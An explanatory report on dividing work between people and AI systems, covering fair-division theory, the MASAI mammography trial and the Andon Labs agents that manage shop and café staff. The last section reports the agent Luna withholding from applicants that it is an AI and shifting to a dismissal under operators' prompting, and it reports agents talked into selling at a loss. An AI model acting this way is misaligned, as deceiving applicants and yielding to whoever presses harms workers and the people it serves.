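The 8-hour assignment is envy-free. Asha's calls take her 2 hours, and Ben's checking would take her 3. Ben's checking takes him 4 hours, and the calls would also take him 4. Neither wants the agent's two tasks, which would take Asha 10 hours and Ben 11.

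The Gini coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.17 between these two assignments, which seems right, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the table. The 9-hour assignment has a lower Gini than the 8-hour one, although it makes Asha work an hour longer without reducing Ben's hours. The 11-hour assignment has a perfect Gini of 0 because it gives Ben five hours of drafting that the agent could do in one, while Asha works as long as she does in the 7-hour assignment. An allocator told only to equalise hours could choose this assignment.

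Economists rule out the 9-hour assignment with another test. A division is *Pareto optimal* if no other division would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. The 9-hour assignment fails this test because the 8-hour one makes Asha better off and leaves Ben and the agent with the same hours.

The result of the proportional test depends on which workers and tasks are counted. All four tasks would take Asha 15 hours, so her fair share among three workers is 5 hours. She works 5 hours in the 7-hour assignment, so by this test it is fair to her. But the 15 hours include 10 hours of drafting and data work that the agent finishes in 2. If the operator counts only the two people and the two tasks left to them, her fair share is 2.5 hours, and she works twice that. As AI agents take over more tasks, an operator could use the first calculation to justify giving one person all the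 remaining work.

Envy-freeness up to one task has a different weakness. Anyone with only one task passes automatically, however long or unpleasant it is. All these results would change if the burdens accounted for what Asha and Ben enjoy as well as their hours, or if either had misreported.

### Prices for chores

These tests can reject a division, but an allocator also needs a way to find a good one. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, study a method that imitates a market. ("Manna" is their word for whatever the group has to divide.) For chores, it works as follows:

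1. Give each task a price, which is what a worker earns by doing it.
2. Require every worker to earn the same amount.
3. Let each worker choose the least burdensome tasks that earn this amount.
4. Adjust the prices until the workers' choices cover every task exactly once.

The result is a *competitive equilibrium*. The prices can be points instead of money, and *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (2019) addresses groups that can't pay compensation. No worker envies another, because they all face the same prices and must earn the same amount, so each could have chosen any other worker's tasks. The division is also Pareto optimal.

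To try it on the checking and the calls, suppose Asha and Ben each earn 1 point and each task is worth 1 point. Asha chooses the calls because they take her 2 hours, while the checking would take her 3. Ben would need 4 hours for either task, so he is content with the checking. Both tasks are taken, which gives the 8-hour assignment.

If Asha and Ben can share a task, there is a second equilibrium, in which the checking pays 1.2 points and the calls pay 0.8. Ben now prefers the checking and does five-sixths of it, which takes him 3 hours and 20 minutes and earns him his point. Asha earns 0.8 from the calls and 0.2 from the last sixth of the checking, which takes her 2.5 hours in all. They could get the same result with whole tasks over six days if Asha did the checking on one day and Ben did it on the other five.

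Neither Asha nor Ben envies the other in either equilibrium, but Asha would prefer the first and Ben the second. The method does not determine which equilibrium to choose. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest the one with the largest product of burdens, which here is the second (2.5 × 3.33 is about 8.3, and 2 × 4 is 8).

This problem arises only with chores. When a group divides things that everybody wants, standard assumptions about preferences imply that any given person is equally well off in every competitive equilibrium. For chores, the number of different equilibrium outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of workers or tasks, whichever is smaller.

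Bogomolnaia and colleagues also prove two results that would frustrate a real team. With three or more workers, any rule that always picks an efficient, envy-free division will sometimes reshuffle the tasks abruptly after a tiny change in how burdensome one worker finds them. And no rule can guarantee both that everybody gets a proportional share and that nobody is worse off when the total amount of work shrinks.

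Suitable prices may not exist when tasks cannot be split. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) points out that an equilibrium with equal earnings would be envy-free, but a single task between two workers has no envy-free division. In 2024, Hosseini's *Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution of Resources and Tasks* still listed as an open problem whether chores can always be divided in a way that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one task.

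Mahara proved a year later that it can, for any number of workers, provided that the burden of a set of tasks is the sum of the individual tasks' burdens. The proof gives every worker a weight and considers the assignments that minimise the weighted total burden. The weights also imply a price for each task. A fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a solution exists without constructing it, shows that for some set of weights, each worker has at least one of these assignments in which the total price of their tasks is no higher than anybody else's. After a tiny adjustment to the burdens to break ties, a step-by-step procedure finds one assignment that works for all the workers at once.

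Mahara also extends the theorem to workers with different entitlements, so an employer could apply it to part-time staff. When the number of workers is fixed, the time needed to find the division grows manageably with the number of tasks.

A stronger guarantee requires a worker's envy to disappear whichever one of their own tasks is dropped, even the lightest. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) shows that for any number of workers from four upwards, some sets of chores cannot be divided this way. A looser version is always possible, according to *Existence of 2-EFX Allocations of Chores* (2025). It allows the envious worker's burden after dropping any one task to be up to twice what the envied worker's tasks would impose on them.

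*Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting* (2026) considers chores in a fixed order, such as the hours of a rota, where each worker must take an unbroken stretch. A division that is envy-free up to one chore always exists here too, but nobody yet knows how hard such a division is to find, or whether it can also be Pareto optimal.

### What team members call fair

Workers may not judge fairness by these definitions. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, using a virtual bakery where a simulated robot decided who decorated which of two kinds of cookie, one easy and one fiddly. Each participant worked alongside a program that they believed was a human teammate.

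In the first study, six people worked eight short rounds under a robot that maximised output and eight under a "fair" robot. The fair robot tried to match everyone equally well to tasks they were good at and tasks they liked. By the researchers' formula, it should have earned 7 out of 7 for fairness, but participants gave it 3.3 and the efficient robot 2.7. Teams also seemed to produce fewer cookies under the fair robot (19 on average, compared with 25).

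To balance the two teammates' contributions, the formula had given the most capable participants less of the work they did best, which they disliked. Chang and colleagues then tried a rule based on the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory of equity, which compares what people get out of a job with what they put in. Their version divides the amount of preferred work each person gets by that person's ability, and tries to make the two teammates' ratios equal. The new robot gave equity a weight of 30% and output a weight of 70%.

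Seven people took part in the second study, and each was the more capable member of the team. The efficient robot gave them the easy cookies in all eight rounds, although they much preferred the fiddly ones. The new robot gave them their preferred kind in 3.6 rounds on average. They rated it higher for respecting preferences (5.1 against 3.7), but only slightly higher for overall fairness (5.0 against 4.9). Four of them were asked which robot they would rather work with next time, and two chose the efficient one.

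These ratings don't match the formal tests well. If only their taste in cookies counted, participants under the efficient robot would have wanted to swap tasks with their teammate, and that division fails even envy-freeness up to one round. Yet they rated it above the middle of the scale. They may also have cared about output or about doing what they were good at, and there might be no envy under a measure of burden that included those feelings.

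The samples were far too small to settle this, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The efficient robot also came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the ratings. The less capable teammate was a program, so the study doesn't show how a person in that role would judge the division. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Claure and colleagues in which weaker players thought the division unfair when they got at most 25% of the turns, while stronger players thought it fair. When weaker players got 33%, both groups thought it fair.

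*‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) reports how students judged an allocator that imitates bargaining. The allocator predicts which offers each worker would accept and proposes a division of tasks that should survive the negotiation. Students imagined working in a restaurant kitchen, a class project or a research team, and could call the proposed division fair or pick an alternative. The proposed division seemed fair to 84% in the kitchen and 86% in the class project, but only 55% in the research team.

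Students who objected in the first two scenarios saw an explanation of what would happen if they insisted: who would refuse, what those people would offer instead, and how the objector would end up no better off. They found this more convincing than a bare statement that the others would refuse or a full list of everybody's costs. An explanation like this would answer Asha's question about why Ben isn't doing the checking. But it shows only that objecting would not help her, which could also be true of an unfair division.

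Whether a division seems fair also depends on what workers know about one another's tasks. Hosseini describes experiments in which people judged divisions that avoid envy by withholding some information to be fairer than divisions that were envy-free up to one item. An operator that wanted fewer complaints could therefore hide colleagues' workloads, making it harder for staff to discover that one of them was doing most of the work.

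## AI that decides how many radiologists read a mammogram

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). This finds more cancers than a single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. In the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, an AI system scored each mammogram for signs of cancer, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

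### From a score to a second reader

The researchers randomly assigned the women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading without AI. The software, Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks over suspicious areas after reading the images without them. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could refer a doubtful case to a meeting of two radiologists.

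If 900 of 1,000 examinations get one reading and 100 get two, the total is 1,100 readings, 45% fewer than the 2,000 needed to read every examination twice. The trial came close to this. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a cut of 44%. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, and giving only those a second reading would have cut readings by about 46%. The actual cut was smaller because the count includes extra readings at meetings, which were about equally common in both groups.

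The AI assigned second readers to the examinations that had most of the cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, radiologists found 72.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations with a score of 10, compared with 1.0 per 1,000 with lower scores. At scores of 1 to 7, they read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found.

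### More cancers found, with fewer readings

| Result | AI-supported | Double reading | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | Yes (p = 0.0021) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
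| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | No (p = 0.084) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | No (p = 0.92) |

The trial's main purpose was to compare the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore established that AI-supported screening was unlikely to result in over 20% more of these cancers, the limit the researchers had set in advance. A press release on ecancer said that AI-supported screening "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval is too wide to establish a reduction.

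Lång and colleagues considered the saved work when they chose that limit. In effect, they would accept up to one extra cancer diagnosed between screenings per 2,800 women or so, in return for about 900 fewer readings per 1,000 women. The language models that traded accuracy against a worker's enjoyment also had an exchange rate, but nobody had chosen it. Lång and colleagues published theirs, so a hospital or a patient can object to it.

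The trial can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing the second reader from most examinations should, if anything, have lowered detection. The scores and marks probably helped radiologists find the extra cancers, and a hospital that copied only the routing might find fewer cancers.

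Other ways of using AI have produced smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by only about 4%. MASAI used a single reading centre and one AI product. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these might never have caused harm, although the number of low-grade ones did not rise.

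### Learning to defer

MASAI's rule has a fixed cut-off and doesn't account for how often a particular radiologist makes mistakes. Computer scientists have a more general method, *learning to defer*, in which a system learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Older systems passed on any case they were unsure about, even if the person was likely to do no better. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) used samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should give it.

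The rejector should send a case to the person when

C × P(machine is wrong) > C × P(person is wrong) + T

Here C is the cost of a mistake and T is the cost of the person's time. Both probabilities are for the individual case, since a person who is more accurate on average may be less accurate on this one. The right-hand side is the average of a cost given in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), which charges a fixed amount for consulting the expert and more if the expert is wrong. In medicine, C would usually be higher for a missed cancer than for a false alarm.

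Suppose the AI agent in Asha's team checks invoices for fraud, and each wrong decision costs €200. On one invoice, the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, so its expected error cost is €20. Asha has a 3% chance of being wrong, so her expected error cost is €6. Her time costs another €10, which brings her total to €16, so she gets the invoice. On an easier invoice, the agent has a 4% chance of error and Asha has a 1% chance. The agent keeps this one because its expected cost is €8 and Asha's is €12 including her time, although she would be more reliable.

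With several experts, the allocator compares all the totals and picks the lowest. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert a separate error cost and time cost. Suppose Ben's time costs €5 per invoice, and he often deals with the supplier on invoice B:

| | AI agent | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice A | 10% × 200 = €20 | 3% × 200 + 10 = €16 | 5% × 200 + 5 = €15 |
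| Invoice B | 20% × 200 = €40 | 10% × 200 + 10 = €30 | 5% × 200 + 5 = €15 |

Ben is the cheapest choice for both invoices. If he has time for only one, an allocator that takes them in order gives him A and Asha B, for a total of €45. Giving A to Asha and B to Ben costs €31. When workloads are limited, the allocator has to consider the whole batch at once.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert. An optimiser then looks for the assignment with the lowest expected error cost that keeps everybody within their workload limit. In tests with nine simulated analysts, the system cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

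Alves and colleagues point out that, without limits, an analyst who was better than everyone else at every case would get all of them, much as Asha got all the human work in the 7-hour assignment. They also warn against training the classifier only on the cases it will keep, because it would then do worst on the cases it normally passes on, which it would have to handle whenever staff were away.

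An allocator also has to find out how good each person is. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn this during the work while keeping within each worker's long-run capacity. But an allocator that judges skill from past decisions can be misled, because an analyst who wanted fewer difficult alerts could get some of them wrong on purpose.

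### Fewer readings, but harder ones

Workload limits in these systems usually cap the number of cases, and MASAI likewise counts every reading as one unit of work. But in the example of 1,000 mammograms, high-risk examinations make up 10% of the readings under double reading and 18% under the AI rule (200 of 1,100). If a low-risk reading takes 30 seconds and a high-risk one takes 100, the AI rule cuts total reading time from 20.6 hours to 13.1, a 36% drop, while the number of readings drops by 45%.

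High-risk examinations would make up much more of radiologists' reading if the software cleared the 900 low-risk examinations without a radiologist. Radiologists would then read for only 5.6 hours, but every examination they saw would be high-risk.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, measured reading times, which Lång and colleagues did not. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had labelled normal, 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those where it prompted them to look again. The differences may partly reflect radiologists' trust in the label, not just how easy the images were to read.

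Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 working years annually across the country. But if the share of women recalled rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra follow-up would take 4.6 working years, more than the time saved. In MASAI, the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

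### Attention and skill

A low score removes the second reader and also indicates to the remaining one that cancer is unlikely. If the score is wrong, the patient may lose both the second reading and the remaining reader's vigilance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers found a median of 39% of cancers when the AI system had wrongly cleared the mammogram, compared with 71% when it had not. They also spent less time looking at the cancer when the system had missed it. Experienced radiologists coped well with the system's false alarms but were often misled by its misses, according to an editorial quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

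Low scores are fairly common among cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested MASAI's version of Transpara on past Norwegian examinations. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 87% scored 10, compared with only 45% of those that appeared later. MASAI's rule would have assigned one reader to the other 55% of these later cancers, although some may not have been visible to anybody. Since MASAI found no increase in cancers between screenings, any loss of attention was probably small or outweighed by the help from the scores and marks.

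Skill might decline more slowly. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths in the bowel on a video screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how Polish doctors who regularly used such software performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall, and an odds ratio of 0.69 after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

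This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the software may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

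| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant only for the less experienced doctors. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the software's removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last period.

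Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Even a temporary loss should worry hospitals, because their staff would be in the Polish doctors' position whenever the software failed, as it did for 342 women in MASAI. Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better when they later worked without it, but the study covered only six doctors.

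MASAI offers some indirect evidence on whether working with AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. If their unaided reading had weakened, they should have found fewer cancers than expected in the group without AI. They found 5.0 per 1,000 participants in that group, which matches the rate the researchers had expected from the existing programme. But recruitment lasted only 20 months, and a decline could take longer.

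None of these studies tested whether people lose skill because an allocator gives them fewer cases to practise on. Beginners may be most at risk. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so over 90% of examinations in the AI group were closed to less experienced radiologists. A hospital that adopted this rule permanently might have to give trainees extra readings for practice.

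### Who answers for a miss

Suppose a mammogram scores 9, one radiologist sees nothing wrong, and the woman finds a lump a year later. Under double reading, two radiologists would have shared responsibility for the mistake. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the recall decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet existing legal requirements, since the law on AI reading mammograms without a radiologist is unsettled. But the AI system, rather than the radiologist, decided that only one person would read this mammogram.

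The hospital chose the software and the cut-off, so it should answer for that part of the decision. It could, for example, have assigned two readers to scores of 8 and 9 as well. The 1,000 examinations would then have taken about 1,300 readings, and the saving would have fallen from 45% to 35%, but the second readers would also have covered a group in which Lång and colleagues found 4.7 cancers per 1,000. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled a similar choice with different software. One setting saved 44% of the work and missed one cancer that double reading had found, while another saved 37% and missed none.

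Hovda and colleagues understand the European Union's AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care, but note that "overseen" still needs to be defined. A radiologist can overrule the software on a single mammogram, but can't tell from one case whether the cut-off is too high. To find out, the hospital would have to follow up the women whose mammograms got only one reading, and do so again whenever the software or the X-ray equipment changed.

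## An AI manager with human staff in a shop and a café

The software in the Swedish trial made one kind of assignment, under a rule people had set in advance. In April 2026, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs gave two AI agents most of a manager's job. Luna runs a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Both hire staff, plan shifts and answer requests for time off.

Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, and it started with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but they had no staff.

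### What the agents control

Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease, a company credit card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and advertised jobs online. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, mostly without human input. When it gets stuck, it asks the "Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs.

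Luna uses Anthropic's Claude models, but reports differ on which one. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8, and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photo of the shop's iPad in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), from December, shows Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs has probably switched models during the year, which would mean that different models have managed the staff under the name Luna.

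Mona uses Google's Gemini (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). Mona began work on 18 April and manages the café's orders, finances and supplier contracts (Business Today, *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe*, 2026). When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026).

Luna manages the shop's employees, but Andon Labs legally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. When the shop opened, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." The arrangement protects the staff from the worst mistakes and makes Andon Labs responsible for whatever the agent does to them.

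### Shifts and leave

Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, then emailed every employee to ask if anyone could come in. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, found this ironic because that was the day the manager most needed to be alert.

The best figures on leave and lateness come from TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder about Andon Labs' own posts. Between them, Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warning for any of the 27 unexcused late arrivals by staff.

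Approving every request is not bad in itself. People often ask for leave when it suits everybody, and a good human manager might have approved most of these requests too. An agent that refused one request in ten at random would still approve 26 in a row about 6% of the time. More worryingly, The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result.

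Suppose Asha asks for Friday off, and the allocator considers only whether she would like it. Somebody else has to do the checking and the calls. If Ben does both, he works 8 hours, compared with none in the 7-hour assignment. If Ben already has Friday off, nobody can do the checking, because the agent can't. Asha mentions neither problem in her message, so the allocator has to look at the rota to find them.

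Luna also approved shifts on all seven days of a week, which may have broken California labour law. The state can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day, and Andon Labs, as the employer, would owe it. PC Gamer reported that Mona often messaged baristas in Stockholm when they were off duty.

An allocator can also fail by not assigning a necessary task to anyone. Two doctors, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited Andon Market in June and tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't take their money because staff weren't authorised to accept payment. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

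### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna had written an employee handbook six days before hiring. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days meant a formal written warning, and further lateness could mean dismissal. Andon Labs said the handbook later "disappeared" from the agent's memory.

One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Only six shifts began on time, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days and none of the lateness was excused, the employee should have received a written warning under Luna's own rule, with at least 14 shifts left to improve.

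*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides lateness. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then tried to cancel it, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store while nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

Andon Labs staff eventually asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but did not recommend dismissal. It proposed a verbal caution, according to TechFeed, or a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.

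A researcher then told Luna that several formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs considered the recommendation and chose dismissal. They also delivered the news, because Luna thought it should come in a conversation.

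Andon Labs announced on 14 August that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had fired a human before, and admitted that Luna had needed "a nudge". Luna in fact received two nudges, both towards dismissal. An employer who asks whether somebody is really the right fit usually thinks they aren't.

Accounts conflict on whether Luna had warned the employee earlier. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, attributes the claim about warnings to Andon Labs. But TechFeed reports 27 late arrivals without a warning, a figure it takes from an earlier Andon Labs post. Both could be true if the warnings came after that count, or if people at Andon Labs gave them instead of Luna. It is still odd that a researcher had to tell Luna about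 the warnings, unless they had dropped out of its memory as well. The published accounts don't settle whether Luna warned the employee, which matters to the employee because Luna's handbook listed a written warning as a step before dismissal.

### The same case with other models

Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models generally did so more consistently, but GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After a social media user predicted that the older GPT-4o wouldn't fire the employee, Andon Labs tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of its runs. With only three runs, a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still have a one in eight chance of recommending it every time.

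The search for a replacement went worse. Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the right experience. In all 21 of Andon Labs' replays, the models recommended the same person, and they treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them of what the dismissed employee had done, the models switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays.

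That did not fix the problem for long. Luna failed to reach any of the referees, gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway, and again recommended hiring. It also recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally made one successful reference check a condition of the job. Nobody could meet the condition, so the candidate did not get the job.

### The shop's money

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, though the founders thought this unlikely. After four months, the shop was down $62,000, which would leave $38,000 of the original $100,000. The Hustle puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so if the rent comes out of Luna's budget, it accounts for $30,000 of the loss.

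The December photo of the shop's iPad shows an unlabeled button with the figure $26,247.21, which may be the shop's balance. If so, the shop lost only about $12,000 between August and December, much less than four months' rent. Sales may have improved, or Andon Labs may have added money or paid some of the bills.

Mona's café has had trouble too. By May it had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

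Lenient management probably explains only a small part of these losses. An unexpected closure costs a day's sales, and Retail Owners Institute reported that the shop's early sales totaled only $2,000. Poor buying looks like a bigger problem. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the rest on sale. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), citing Andon Labs' own post, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

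### Cameras, pay and job adverts

Luna was less lenient about phone use. It can see still images from the shop's security camera, and after it noticed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it added stricter phone rules to the handbook. Claw Times attributes this account to NBC News and quotes Petersson as saying that it "feels dystopian".

According to SUCCESS, Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired. The gap is hard to interpret because Luna had only about three employees, and it could reflect differences in experience or duties, or a single negotiation. Luna negotiates pay itself, so one guess is that it gave more to the person who asked for more. If so, an agent with no intention to discriminate could still underpay people who are less inclined to haggle.

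Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. It said being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Luna therefore withheld a fact it expected to matter to applicants. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* describes the same behaviour in its summary of Andon Labs' launch post.

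### Saying yes to whoever asks

Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that profitability and brand growth were the measures of its success. But its decisions about staff better fit the objective of granting requests, because it tended to give whoever it was dealing with what they asked for.

Luna's leniency harmed colleagues or the shop, and sometimes the employee who had asked. When Luna gave somebody the day off without arranging cover, either a colleague had to come in or the shop lost a day's sales. If an employee volunteered for seven days in a row, a careful manager would have refused for that employee's sake. The employee who kept arriving late was excused for months and then lost the job, which an early warning might have saved.

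This objective also favours people who ask often. Suppose Ben requests every Friday off and Asha never requests anything. An allocator that always agrees will be kind to Ben each time, but it will give Asha every Friday shift. Colleagues who notice will start asking too, whether or not they need the time off, and the allocator will then learn very little from requests about who needs it most.

The dismissal may be another example of the same pattern, although it looks like an exception. By then, the people making requests were Luna's operators, and their questions suggested what they wanted. Luna moved from a caution to dismissal as they added information and pressure. The information alone might have been enough, since a failed written warning is a good reason to go further. GPT-5.6 Terra's three refusals show that a model did not have to recommend dismissal in this case.

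### Agreeableness, memory or nobody asking

One explanation is that training makes models too agreeable, which AI researchers call sycophancy. GPT-4o, which was notorious for it, was also reluctant to dismiss the employee. Agents that Andon Labs had worked with before had the same weakness. In Project Vend, a shop experiment with Anthropic, staff talked an agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away the stock.

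But Luna could also refuse people. It told the employee to stop, tightened the phone rules and rejected job applications from computer science students who had no retail experience.

Limited memory is another possible explanation. A language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and older material is lost unless the system saves and retrieves it. In The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), Petersson gave this explanation for Mona's repeated ordering mistakes. It also fits the missing handbook and the lost rota. It does not explain why Luna still proposed a mild response after finding the handbook, or why every model wanted to hire a candidate with obvious warning signs.

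The agents may also have acted mainly when somebody prompted them. A request for leave arrives as a message that needs an answer, but no message prompts the agent to consider the colleague who will have to cover or a rule in the handbook. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge for long periods and at acting on their own initiative. The phone rule seems to count against this explanation, though it is unclear from the reports what led Luna to look at the camera images.

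The explanations probably work together. Lost memory and the lack of a prompt can explain why Luna let so much lateness pass, while agreeableness better explains why it was mild once it had the facts. Andon Labs could tell them apart by rerunning the 26 leave requests with the rota and handbook in the prompt. The main problem would be missing information if the models then refused the requests that left a shift uncovered, and agreeableness if they still approved them. In the controlled tests of accuracy against enjoyment, models saw both sides of the tradeoff as numbers, whereas a leave request shows only one.

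Without waiting for the answer, an operator could add a few lines of ordinary code that reject any request for time off that would leave a shift uncovered, or send it to a person. The same code could count late arrivals and issue the warning on the third. The reference check eventually worked because Andon Labs made it a condition instead of a reminder.

### How far two sites can take us

Luna and Mona show that such failures can happen with real staff, but not how common they are. The count of 26 leave requests covers both sites, and no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. Petersson believes a human would have fired the employee much sooner, which is plausible, but plenty of human managers also put off difficult conversations.

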